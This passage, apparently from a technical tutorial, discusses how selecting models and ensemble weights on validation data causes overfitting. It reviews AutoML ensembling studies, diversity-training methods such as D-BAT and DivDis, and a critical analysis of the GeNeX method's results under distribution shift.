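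Setting aside a validation set lets the combiner learn from predictions on examples the members did not train on, but it leaves less data for training the members. With 5-fold cross-validation, the developer trains five versions of each member, each on a different four-fifths of the data, and each version predicts the fifth it did not train on. The combiner learns from these out-of-fold predictions, which cover every example. For a new example, the developer averages the predictions of each member's five versions and passes the averages to the combiner.

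Even out-of-fold predictions can leak a little information about the held-out labels. Suppose a dataset has five examples labelled "yes" and five labelled "no", and a member predicts each one after training on the other nine. A useless member that always predicts the share of "yes" labels in its training data will predict 44 percent for each "yes" example, because four of the other nine are "yes", and 56 percent for each "no" example. A flexible combiner can learn to answer "yes" at 44 percent and "no" at 56 percent, which is right on all ten examples. This rule is worthless on new examples, because the member, now trained on all ten, predicts 50 percent for every one of them.

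Keeping the same mix of classes in every part removes this leak. A weighted average with no negative weights can't exploit it either, because recovering the label requires inverting the member's prediction. Leakage also occurs if the parts share patients or near-duplicate examples.

### Tests in automated machine learning

Most tests of these methods come from automated machine learning (AutoML), where programs such as Auto-sklearn train many models and then combine them. Purucker, Schneider and colleagues looked at ten open-source AutoML systems in *Q(D)O-ES* (2023). Six build such ensembles by default, and five of the six use greedy selection.

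Purucker and colleagues tested whether a more thorough search would find better ensembles. Their two methods keep a population of ensembles, recombine them and add models at random. One, QO-ES, keeps the ensembles with the lowest validation loss. The other, QDO-ES, also keeps ensembles with different levels of diversity. They compared the two methods with greedy selection and the best single model on 71 classification datasets, using up to 50 models from a four-hour Auto-sklearn run. They measured the area under the ROC curve and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy in each class), and analysed two-class and multi-class tasks separately.

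The new methods ranked significantly better than greedy selection in all four comparisons on validation data, but none of the differences was significant on test data, even though the new methods had 108 settings each to choose from and greedy selection had two. On test data, all the ensemble methods still beat the best single model on average, but on some datasets an ensemble did worse, which never happened on validation data.

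Purucker and colleagues suspect Auto-sklearn's validation procedure, which holds out a single third of the training data, but they did not test this by repeating the comparison with cross-validation. Diversity had a mixed effect. QDO-ES ranked ahead of QO-ES on validation data in all four comparisons, but behind it on test data in three. Every ensemble method did consistently better when the library kept models from many algorithm families instead of just the top 50 models. The more varied libraries contained about 15 algorithms on average, compared with about 3 in the top-50 libraries.

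Greedy selection can return only weights that are multiples of a simple fraction, such as 1/50, and add up to 1. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, is less restricted. It draws sets of weights at random and gradually shifts its draws towards those with the best validation scores. In *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML*, Purucker and Beel (2023) compared the two methods on models from AutoGluon. CMA-ES did better for balanced accuracy, but for the area under the ROC curve it overfitted until they adjusted its weights to resemble those from greedy selection.

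The differences on individual datasets were often tiny. On the cmc dataset, the area under the curve was 0.739 for both greedy selection and the adjusted version of CMA-ES, 0.735 for plain CMA-ES, and 0.730 for the best single model. Plain CMA-ES scored much higher than greedy selection on a few datasets, such as Shuttle (1.0 against 0.9286). Shuttle has seven classes, and a model that ranks six of them perfectly and one no better than chance would average 0.9286, so the whole gain there may come from a single class.

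Pineda Arango and colleagues compared many more combiners on collections with over 240 datasets in total. Their own method is a small neural network trained on the members' validation predictions. One version gives the members different weights for each example, and the other predicts the answer directly. To keep the network from relying on only a few members, they hide each member with a probability of 75 percent during training. The table shows the average test log loss for three of the collections, relative to the best single model, so values below 1 are improvements.

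| Method | Text classification | Image classification | Tabular classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of the top 50 | 0.83 | 3.31 | 1.09 |
| Greedy selection | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| CMA-ES | 1.24 | 4.17 | 1.35 |
| Linear stacking | 0.76 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Stacking with gradient-boosted trees | 0.72 | 1.94 | 1.43 |
| Neural network, weights for each example | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
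| Neural network, direct prediction | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

Greedy selection is the only method in the table that improves on the best single model in all three collections. A few datasets with very high ratios can dominate these averages, and the results for CMA-ES vary widely. The classification errors of CMA-ES were only 0.95 to 1.03 times those of the best single model, so its predicted classes were usually reasonable but its probabilities were poor.

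Across all datasets, the neural network that sets weights for each example had the best average rank, but its lead over greedy selection was not substantial. It was significantly better in four collections whose tasks had many classes. Training the direct-prediction version on less of the validation data made it worse, though only modestly in three collections.

*PSEO* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain over simpler ensembles. Its method chooses a subset of the models, stacks them in one to five layers, and uses Bayesian optimisation to tune six settings, including the number of members and layers. To choose the subset, it adds the members' squared errors to the average product of the errors for each pair of members, with one setting controlling how much weight the pairs get. A small sum means the members are accurate and tend to err on different examples.

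Xu and colleagues used 80 datasets with an average of 437 candidate models each. They trained on 60 percent of the data, validated on 20 percent and tested on the remaining 20 percent. The next table gives average test ranks among 16 methods.

| Method | Average test rank |
|---|---|
| PSEO | 2.96 |
| AutoGluon's stacking strategy | 6.19 |
| Greedy selection | 7.78 |
| CMA-ES | 8.53 |
| Best single model | 10.79 |

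Ranks don't show how large the improvements are. In a separate comparison using AutoGluon's set of models, PSEO reduced test loss by an average of 10.4 percent relative to the best single model, and AutoGluon by 4.0 percent. Each had two hours in total. In the main comparison, PSEO spent an additional hour tuning the ensemble, while greedy selection had no extra time.

PSEO searches the validation set even more thoroughly than QO-ES, yet its advantage carried over to test data. One plausible reason is that it fits its combiners on out-of-fold predictions from the training data and uses the validation set mainly to choose among settings. It also trains new models in every layer, which take both the original inputs and the earlier predictions, so it can learn relationships that no weighted average of the earlier models could express. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much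 each factor contributed.

According to *HAPEns* (Maier and Purucker, 2026), greedy selection was still the usual method in AutoML. The paper cites *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, as part of the evidence that combining trained models substantially improves performance. Its method searches for ensembles that balance predictive performance against memory use. On 83 classification datasets, this method found significantly better compromises between performance and hardware use than greedy selection did, but that doesn't show that it overfits less.

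### Why a hundred members can be as safe as one

Choosing 100 models from 10,000 seems riskier than choosing one from 100, since there are vastly more ways to do it. Bax and Kooti (2016), in *Ensemble Validation*, prove that the members' average error has nearly the same guarantee in both cases. Suppose a developer chooses s of m classifiers, all fixed before anyone looked at the n validation examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the members' average true error exceeds their average validation error by at most

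(1/√(2n)) × [1.06 √(ln(m/s) + ln(1/δ)) + 3.22].

Only the ratio m/s matters, and it is 100 in both cases. In the normal model from earlier, if all the models are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of 100 is expected to score 2.51 standard errors too high. The top 100 of 10,000 score 2.67 too high on average, and the single best of 10,000 is expected to score 3.85 too high. A few extremely lucky scores have little effect on an average over 100 members.

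However, the constants in the formula are large. With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, it gives a margin of 13.7 points, while the ordinary bound for choosing one classifier from 100 is 6.2 points. Bax and Kooti also describe how to tune the bound to a particular case, which reduces the margin to about 7.2 points for 100 members chosen from 10,000.

The bound covers the average error of the individual members, which is also the error of a predictor that picks one member at random for each example. It doesn't cover the gap between validation and true error for a vote or an average of predictions. In the earlier example with 1,000 random guessers, the half the developer kept scored only 0.4 points too high on average, but their majority vote scored 7 points too high. A vote's true error is guaranteed only to be at most twice the members' average true error, because at least half the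 members must be wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

Choosing the weights adds to the risk of overfitting. With up to 50 picks from 50 models, greedy selection could return any of about 10²⁹ ensembles. By the earlier guarantee for candidates fixed in advance, their measured accuracies on 1,000 examples could be off by up to 19 percentage points. With up to ten picks, there are about 75 billion possible ensembles and the margin is 12 points. Averaging the top K models equally, with their ranking fixed in advance, leaves 50 possible ensembles and a margin of 6 points. Actual errors are usually much smaller because the ensembles resemble each other, but the comparison shows how much limiting the weights can reduce the scope for overfitting.

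### A procedure for 1,000 examples

The developer with 1,000 examples and 100 configurations could build an ensemble as follows:

1. **Data.** Store each configuration's out-of-fold predictions from 5-fold cross-validation, using the same five parts for all of them. Keep related examples, such as scans from one patient, in the same part.
2. **Library.** Keep up to 50 configurations, including the best few from every type of model.
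3. **Selection.** Run greedy selection with log loss and repeated picks, starting from the best three to five models. Stop after 10 to 20 picks.
4. **Weights.** Use the pick counts, which can't be negative and add up to 1 after division. Don't fit unrestricted weights on so few examples.
5. **Check.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 using the predictions for four of the parts, and score the ensemble on the fifth. Rotate through all five parts. Do the same for the best single model and for an equal-weight average of the top ten.

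The limits in steps 3 and 4 are based on judgement, not on tests of which values work best. In the experiments by Purucker and colleagues, greedy selection made 50 picks, but its ensembles contained about 8.5 different models on average. The check in step 5 takes little compute because it reuses the stored predictions and requires no training.

The clearest sign of overfitting is a gain that shrinks on data not used for selection. Suppose the greedy ensemble beats the best single model by 2 points on the selection data but by only 0.3 points on the held-out parts. If the two disagree on 4 percent of the 1,000 examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.04/1,000) ≈ 0.6 points, so the 0.3-point gain could easily be chance.

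Another warning sign is that the selected members change completely from one rotation to the next, unless the models are similar enough to replace each other. A weak model that brings a large improvement, as D did, is also suspect. If it really complements the others, it should also help on the left-out parts. If greedy selection doesn't clearly beat the equal-weight average on those parts, the developer should use the average, because it has fewer choices fitted to the validation data.

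## Diverse ensembles when test data differ from validation data

The procedure for 1,000 examples relies on future data coming from the same population as the validation data. Otherwise, a model can pass every check and still fail. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate this with the task of telling cows from camels when every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier might learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds. Both would label every photograph from this source correctly, so their validation scores would be equal even on a million photographs. But only the classifier that recognises the animals would correctly label a cow in a desert.

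The problem also occurs in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A model can score well by detecting the drain but miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Lee and colleagues call such data underspecified, following *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

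If two models each have a true error of at most ε on the source population, they disagree on at most 2ε of its examples, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. With ε = 1 percent, they agree on at least 98 percent of the source population, but this does not limit how often they disagree on other populations.

A larger validation set can make the developer more likely to choose the wrong model. Suppose 1 percent of the source photographs have an unusual background. The background classifier is wrong on only those photographs, so it is right 99 percent of the time, while the animal classifier is right 97 percent of the time on any background. With 100 validation photographs, the developer picks the background classifier about 84 percent of the time. With 1,000, the developer picks it almost always. If half the photographs in the new population have unusual backgrounds,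 the background classifier's accuracy falls to 50 percent, while the animal classifier's stays at 97 percent.

### When validation keeps the right order

Many shifts in the data, such as the one to the new ImageNet test set, lower every model's score but barely change the models' order. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured how well the order is preserved in biology. They trained 48 networks in each repetition and calculated the rank correlation between validation loss and loss on the new data, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.77 for predicting properties of molecules, including molecules with unfamiliar structures, but only 0.19 for predicting responses to new drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks.

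In one of the protein tasks, every variant in the new data was fitter than the fittest one in the training data. The networks that did best on the new data were four times as wide as those with the lowest validation loss, and were trained with about twice the learning rate. Choosing by validation loss gave a mean squared error of 22.92, while the best available network had 20.58.

Nagarsekar and colleagues had hoped to choose better by measuring properties of the trained networks, such as how sharply the training loss curves around their parameters. None of their measures reliably beat validation loss. On the other protein task, one measure beat it in all 20 repetitions, but by picking collapsed networks, which gave nearly the same prediction for every protein.

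A developer who has unlabelled examples from the new population can sometimes correct the validation score. If p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the probabilities of an input x in the source and target populations, then

target error = average over the source of [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] × loss(f(x), y).

*SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that approximate physical simulations, uses this formula to choose models without target labels. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) traces the formula's use in cross-validation to a 2007 paper by Sugiyama and colleagues. The formula requires the relation between inputs and answers to be the same in both populations, so it fails if, say, the new hospital defines the disease differently.

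In the cow example, each photograph with an unusual background gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each ordinary one a weight of about 0.5. The background classifier's weighted error is then 50 percent, which is correct. But a set of 1,000 photographs contains only about ten unusual ones, which together carry half the weight, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from 40 target photographs. A larger validation set does help here, because it contains more of the rare examples. If the source has no unusual backgrounds at all, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

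Missing labels can add a second bias. For example, a hospital may have test results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both this bias and a shift in inputs, assuming that the decision to test depended only on recorded features. On intensive-care records, their estimates of a model's error in the target population were more accurate than those from methods that correct for only one of the two.

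### Training models to disagree

Averaging several models doesn't help them recognise cows in unfamiliar settings if they all rely on the background. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest feature that works, so models trained with different random seeds often learn the same shortcut. In 2022 two groups proposed training models to agree on the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data from a different distribution, so that at least one model would have to use another feature.

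Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their method D-BAT. It first trains one model normally. For a two-class task, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second models give to class 1 on an unlabelled example. D-BAT trains the second model to minimise

average loss on the labelled data + α × average of −ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] on the unlabelled data,

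where α sets how much disagreement counts. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.71. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it falls to −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Two features, such as colour and shape, both predict the label perfectly in the training data, and the first model uses only colour. If the unlabelled data contain every combination of the features that is missing from the training data, the second model will use only shape. Without such combinations, training the second model to disagree with the first does not push it to switch features. The method can also fail if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training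 images, because the second model can then keep the shortcut and reverse its answers on the unlabelled images.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared network. It makes their predictions on the unlabelled data statistically independent instead of opposite, by minimising the mutual information

Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))],

where a and b are the answers of two heads and the sum runs over all pairs of answers. A head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer uses the same feature, so opposite answers are not evidence of a new one. The mutual information is zero only if one head's answer carries no information about the other's. A further term keeps each head from giving the same answer to everything.

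The developer must then pick a head. Lee and colleagues do this by labelling the target examples on which the heads disagree most. In a two-class task, exactly one of two disagreeing heads is right, and each label shows which one. If the better head is right in 90 percent of disagreements, a majority of five labels identifies it 99 percent of the time. Most of their experiments used 16 labels. Choosing between two similar models takes far more labels, because the models rarely disagree and neither is right much more often than the other.

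Both methods did well on data built to contain a perfect shortcut. In one test, the training photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary two-member ensemble. Using target labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0 percent, so DivDis's advantage came from having a different model to pick.

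The next table gives D-BAT's test accuracy, in percent, on less artificial data. In Camelyon17, models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Two ordinary models, averaged | Better of two D-BAT models | Two D-BAT models, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, imperfect shortcut | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| Office-Home (household objects) | 50.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
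| Camelyon17, unlabelled images from the test hospital | 80.3 | 80.9 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled images from elsewhere | 80.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 85.9 |

DivDis reached 90.4 percent on Camelyon17. On Office-Home, D-BAT's gain was within the margin of error. Where D-BAT helped most, the better of its two models did better alone than when averaged with the other. This is expected because if one model recognises animals and the other backgrounds, their average does not clearly favour either label for a cow on sand. Training for disagreement therefore mainly produces better candidates, and the developer still needs information about the target population to choose among them.

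### Later tests of disagreement

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) found that the performance of D-BAT and DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer on every unlabelled example, as if all the cows were on sand and all the camels on grass, and DivDis when the shortcut was right half the time. D-BAT penalises agreement with the shortcut, but in that second case a correct classifier agrees with it on half the examples. With the wrong kind of unlabelled data, accuracy fell by up to 30 points.

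The choice of network mattered almost as much. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and the best combination differed between datasets. In one experiment, D-BAT reached 89 percent accuracy with a simple network and 57 percent with a ResNet, a common image-recognition design. When only the unlabelled data changed, the simple network's accuracy fell to 55 percent and the ResNet's rose to 77 percent.

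Training more than two models did not help. Benoit and colleagues give a theoretical reason why diversity alone can't be enough. For m target examples with two classes, there can be 2m − 1 models that all fit the training data, yet no two agree on more than half the target examples and none is right on more than half. The method must also happen to favour the right features. All these accuracies are for the best model found. The researchers assumed an oracle would pick it, so a developer with few target labels might do worse.

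Unlabelled target data are not always available, so *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) makes the members disagree on the hardest training images instead. The method trains only the last two layers and compares one random pair of members at a time, which reduces computation enough to use it on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, five members trained this way reached 43.0 percent accuracy when averaged, compared with 37.9 percent for a single model, 37.8 for a version of D-BAT and 36.3 for a version of DivDis. With 50 members the method reached 50.6 percent, compared with 42.5 for an ensemble that varied only the training settings.

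More disagreement does not always improve accuracy. In the version of this ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted images, the five members each named a different class for almost every photograph, even ordinary ones. At most one of five different answers can be right, so those members must have averaged about 20 percent accuracy or less. Disagreement is now also used for a separate purpose, detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains output heads to give the right label on clean satellite images and to disagree on blurred ones. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) treats unlabelled examples as probable outliers when its heads disagree about them.

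Good results on one shifted dataset also don't guarantee good results on another. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that if several solutions fit the training data, a model may do well on a shifted test by accident.

### From HeX to GeNeX

A different approach is to use the validation set less. Emmanuel Pintelas, Ioannis Livieris and their co-workers developed it in two stages, beginning with the HeX method in *MobileNet-HeX* (2024). HeX trains many copies of a small image network under different settings and discards those with below-average validation scores. It groups the rest by their predictions on the validation set and keeps the best scorer from each group, so that near-copies can't fill the ensemble. It then fits the ensemble's weights on the same validation set.

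HeX therefore relies on validation scores at nearly every step, including the search for good training settings. GeNeX, its successor, removes many of these uses. Pintelas and Livieris start from a MobileNetV3-Small network pretrained on ImageNet and build a pool of N networks as follows:

1. **Short training.** Train N networks with different seeds, image distortions and other settings for one to three epochs, or passes through the training data. Don't check validation scores or choose checkpoints.
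2. **Crossing.** Pick random pairs of networks and average their parameters. Then give each of the child's weight tensors, or blocks of parameters, a 5 percent chance of mutation, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Retrain only the child's last layer on the training data.
3. **Renewal.** Put a random selection of the children into the final pool. Retrain the others with new settings, add some fresh networks, and use these as the next generation's parents. Repeat until the pool has N networks.

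The second half of the method turns the pool into an ensemble:

4. **Clustering.** Collect each network's predicted probabilities on the validation set, compress them to a few dimensions, and group similar networks with a Gaussian mixture model. A standard measure of how well separated the groups are sets their number.
5. **Experts.** From each group, take the network with the best validation score, the one whose predictions change least when the images are perturbed, the one nearest the group's centre, the one furthest from that centre, and the one least like the other groups.
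6. **Fusion.** Average the parameters of each group's experts to make one network, and retrain its last layer on the training data.
7. **Weights.** Average the fused networks' predictions, using non-negative weights that add up to 1 and give the best validation performance.

The finished ensemble usually has three to five networks, whether the pool had 50 or 500. The networks start from the same pretrained model and train only briefly, which probably keeps them close enough for parameter averaging to work. Where averaging doesn't work, retraining the last layer may repair some of the damage.

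GeNeX still uses the validation set in several places. Clustering uses only the images, not their labels, so it can't favour networks that scored well by chance. But the first expert criterion and the ensemble weights depend on the labels. Using the labels this way leaves much less room for overfitting than choosing among hundreds of checkpoints does. Still, the paper describes only the pool as free of validation feedback, and that description doesn't apply to the whole ensemble.

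### What the formal argument shows

Pintelas and Livieris support the design with the bound on the best of many scores. If N training runs with q checks each have validation losses with random errors of scale s, they derive

expected lowest validation loss ≥ lowest true loss − s√(2 ln(Nq)).

Optimism here means the lowest true loss minus the expected lowest validation loss, so the inequality implies that optimism is at most s√(2 ln(Nq)). The text's claim that optimism grows at least at this rate does not follow. If all the checkpoints made identical predictions, they would have the same score, and adding more would create no optimism.

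Dropping the checks also lowers the bound only slightly. For 500 runs with 20 checks each, √(2 ln 10,000) is about 4.29. Without checkpoint selection, the value falls to √(2 ln 500) ≈ 3.53, which is 18 percent lower. Much of the argument for GeNeX must therefore depend on how its networks behave on shifted data.

For shifted data, Pintelas and Livieris give a second bound. If the classes have different shares in the validation and test populations but the images within each class are alike, a model's true errors in the two populations differ by at most

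M × Σ |test share of class i − validation share of class i|,

where M is the largest expected loss within any class. This covers the earlier example of a hospital with more sick patients. It doesn't cover the paper's own experiments, which hold the class shares fixed and change the images within each class. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the bound would predict no gap at all.

### A split that maximises the shift

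To create a strong shift, Pintelas and Livieris split each dataset so that its training and test images differ as much as possible. A frozen network trained on ImageNet first gives every image a vector of class probabilities. The algorithm then treats each class separately:

1. Assign 30 percent of the images at random to training and the rest to testing.
2. Average the vectors in each part.
3. For each image, measure how far its vector is from the two averages.
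4. Move the 30 percent that are closest to the training average, relative to the test average, into the training part, and the rest into the test part.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two averages stop moving apart, usually after two or three rounds.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two probability vectors P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ).

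The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for vectors with no overlap. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) it is 0.53. The four datasets in the experiments had divergences from 0.14 to 0.55 after the split, compared with about 0.0001 after a random split. Swapping some images back at random gives a milder shift.

The validation set is 30 percent of the training part, so it comes from the same population as the training images. The split therefore tests the situation in the cow example, where validation data contain little information about future images.

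The divergence is a poor predictor of how hard the resulting test is. The deepfake dataset has the highest divergence, 0.545, but GeNeX's validation gap there is only 13 points. Plant disease has a lower divergence, 0.434, and a gap of 167 points. Pneumonia has the lowest divergence, 0.142, and a gap of 87 points. Many of the differences the frozen network measures may have nothing to do with the label.

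### The results

Pintelas and Livieris compared GeNeX with other ways of choosing and combining networks on four two-class image tasks. They scored each method by the geometric mean √(sensitivity × specificity), where sensitivity is the share of positive cases the method classifies correctly and specificity is the same share for negative cases. The tables multiply this by 1,000, so a coin toss scores 500. Validation gaps are in brackets.

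The first table is for random splits. Two of the methods average parameters. Hierarchical weight averaging combines several networks trained in parallel and then combines their saved checkpoints. The self-ensembling network keeps a running average of one network's parameters during training.

| Method, random split | Skin cancer | Deepfakes | Plant disease | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one epoch | 696 (<1) | 658 (<1) | 769 (<1) | 526 (<1) |
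| Best of 500 networks | 802 (8) | 715 (9) | 946 (2) | 929 (<1) |
| Greedy ensemble, ten from 500 | 810 (38) | 760 (36) | 942 (27) | 963 (3) |
| HeX, best scorer per group, 50 networks | 831 (9) | 790 (5) | 967 (3) | 959 (<1) |
| Self-ensembling network | 806 (<1) | 780 (<1) | 948 (<1) | 956 (<1) |
| Hierarchical weight averaging | 812 (<1) | 783 (<1) | 956 (<1) | 943 (<1) |
| GeNeX, 50 networks | 816 (<1) | 788 (<1) | 947 (<1) | 947 (<1) |
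| GeNeX, 500 networks | 823 (<1) | 784 (<1) | 949 (<1) | 951 (<1) |

Without a shift, choosing the best of 500 networks inflated the score by at most 9 points, while greedy selection inflated it by up to 38. The greedy ensemble still scored higher on the test data than the single chosen network on three of the four tasks. GeNeX had very small gaps between validation and test scores but did not have the highest test score on any task.

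The gaps for pneumonia are hard to interpret. The pneumonia validation set has only about 500 images, so a score near 930 has a standard error of about 13 points, yet nearly every method has a gap below 1. All the methods share this validation set, so the chance selection of its images affects all their scores, and "<1" may include negative gaps.

The second table is for the shifted splits.

| Method, shifted split | Skin cancer | Deepfakes | Plant disease | Pneumonia |
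|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one epoch | 672 (54) | 585 (19) | 597 (171) | 533 (120) |
| Three one-epoch networks, averaged | 693 (55) | 605 (16) | 600 (175) | 645 (113) |
| Best of 50 networks | 607 (214) | 507 (234) | 533 (380) | 812 (152) |
| Best of 500 networks | 577 (248) | 445 (298) | 540 (395) | 798 (170) |
| Greedy ensemble, ten from 500 | 584 (295) | 404 (446) | 405 (573) | 711 (288) |
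| HeX, best scorer per group, 50 networks | 675 (192) | 615 (155) | 583 (367) | 817 (170) |
| HeX, central network per group, 50 networks | 698 (98) | 595 (45) | 628 (284) | 840 (103) |
| Self-ensembling network | 721 (39) | 622 (18) | 699 (175) | 847 (102) |
| Hierarchical weight averaging | 706 (45) | 631 (15) | 702 (172) | 856 (95) |
| GeNeX, 50 networks | 718 (46) | 643 (13) | 705 (167) | 861 (87) |
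| GeNeX, 500 networks | 716 (41) | 639 (17) | 698 (183) | 852 (105) |

On the shifted splits, the best of 500 networks and the greedy ensemble have gaps of 170 to 573 points. Selection optimism can explain little of this. For skin cancer, the validation set has about 2,300 images, and a score has a standard error of about 8 points. Even 10,000 checks would inflate the best score by at most 4.29 × 8 ≈ 34 points on average, far less than the gap of 248. The same method's gap on the random split was 8 points. The one-epoch network, which nobody selected, has gaps of 19 to 171 points on the shifted splits. Distribution shift therefore accounts for much of what the experiment measures.

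Selection may still have worsened the effect of the shift. When the number of candidates rose from 50 to 500, the winner's validation score on skin cancer rose from 821 to 825, while its shifted test score fell from 607 to 577. On deepfakes, the validation score rose from 741 to 743 and the test score fell from 507 to 445. In each case, two networks that scored about the same on the validation data differed greatly on the new images. Each score is a single result, so the falls could be due to chance, and on plant disease the test score rose slightly.

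Some of the lowest scores may come from a badly placed decision threshold. A model that is right on 95 percent of one class and 17 percent of the other has a geometric mean of about 0.402. It could still rank the images well and do much better with a different threshold. Also reporting the area under the ROC curve would show whether this happened.

### How much of this is due to GeNeX

With 50 networks, GeNeX had the highest score on the shifted test data for three tasks. It led hierarchical weight averaging by only 3 to 12 points, and the self-ensembling network beat it on skin cancer, 721 to 718. With 500 networks, GeNeX fell behind hierarchical weight averaging on plant disease and pneumonia. Changing the size of GeNeX's pool changed its scores by 2 to 9 points, about as much as its lead over hierarchical weight averaging.

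The results table has no error bars. Pintelas and Livieris report that GeNeX was significantly better than the strongest baselines in a rank test. But if two methods were equally good, one would still beat the other on all four tasks one time in eight. Chance could therefore explain GeNeX's advantage over the other weight-averaging methods, but its advantage over greedy selection on shifted data is far too large for that.

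Differences in training length make the large advantage harder to explain. GeNeX trains its networks for one to three epochs at a time, while the greedy ensemble's networks trained until their validation scores stopped improving. The paper's settings list early stopping for "all base models", which conflicts with its description of GeNeX. An average of three networks trained for one epoch, with no crossing, clustering or fusion, beat the best of 500 by 60 to 160 points on three of the shifted tasks. On pneumonia it was 153 points worse, so short training isn't always safer.

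GeNeX in turn beat those three networks by 25 to 216 points, so early stopping alone doesn't explain its gains. Retraining over several generations may explain some of the difference, because a network can inherit parameters already trained for many epochs. In a separate test, removing any of the five expert criteria lowered the scores, and removing the one for stability under perturbation lowered them most. Pintelas and Livieris also crossed two deliberately overtrained deepfake detectors and found that the child did better on the test images than its parents. They retrained the child's last layer but don't describe a comparison with parents retrained the same way, so the averaging may not explain all of the improvement.

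The two versions of HeX provide a cleaner test of whether validation scores are misleading. Both group a pool of identically trained networks by their predictions. One version then picks the network with the best validation score in each group, while the other picks the network nearest the group's centre. On shifted data, the central networks did better in seven of eight comparisons across pools of 50 and 500, by 4 to 55 points. On random splits, they did worse in seven of eight, by 2 to 21 points. This suggests that choosing by validation score helps when the population stays the same and can hurt when it changes, although these results also lack error bars.

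### A more decisive comparison

To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to score every model on the validation set, on untouched images from the same population, and on the shifted images. If a winner scored 825, 817 and 577, selection and chance would account for 8 points of its gap, and the shift for 240. GeNeX's experiments lack the second score, and the random splits are only a rough substitute because their networks were trained on different images.

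The experiment should also change one part of the method at a time:

| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Do validation checks do harm? | Best checkpoint or a preset one | Training runs and their length |
| Does short training help? | Number of epochs | Settings, with no selection by score |
| Does crossing networks help? | Averaged parents or parents trained further | Total computation and retraining of the last layer |
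| Do the five criteria help? | Chosen or random experts | Pool, groups and number of experts |
| Do fitted weights help? | Fitted or equal weights | The fused networks |

Every method should have the same pretrained network, amount of computation, number of networks at prediction time and rule for setting the decision threshold. Tuning effort also affects the comparison. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2021 that carefully tuned ordinary training matched most methods designed for shifted data when all of them chose their models the same way.

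Detecting small differences would require repeated splits and training runs. If the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 10 points across repetitions, the average of 16 repetitions would have a standard error of 2.5 points, just enough to detect a 5-point lead. At least one of the shifts should also be real, such as the change of hospital in Camelyon17, because a method that works on the most different images a splitting algorithm can find may still do poorly on images from a new scanner.

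## Measuring and reporting the finished model

Every finished model needs a score on untouched data from the same population as the validation set, because the validation score used to choose it is partly due to luck.

This is as true of an ensemble as of a single selected model. In the earlier formula for squared error (average member error minus disagreement), the first term is too low if the developer chose the members for their low validation errors, and averaging the predictions does not correct this. Choosing members that combine well on the validation set can also make the second term too high. In the greedy selection example, members A, B and D had an average error of 2.83 on the validation examples and 2.92 on new ones. Their disagreement was 2.56 on the validation examples but only 1.17 on new ones, which explains most of the rise in the ensemble's error.

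### A test set used once

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled examples and uses 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The procedure is:

1. Choose the winner, or the ensemble's members and weights, using only the training and validation sets.
2. Fix everything else that affects the predictions or the score, including the data preparation, the decision threshold and the metric.
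3. Do any final retraining by rules set beforehand.
4. Score the finished model on the test set once, and publish the result with a confidence interval.

For an accuracy p measured on n independent examples, an approximate 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

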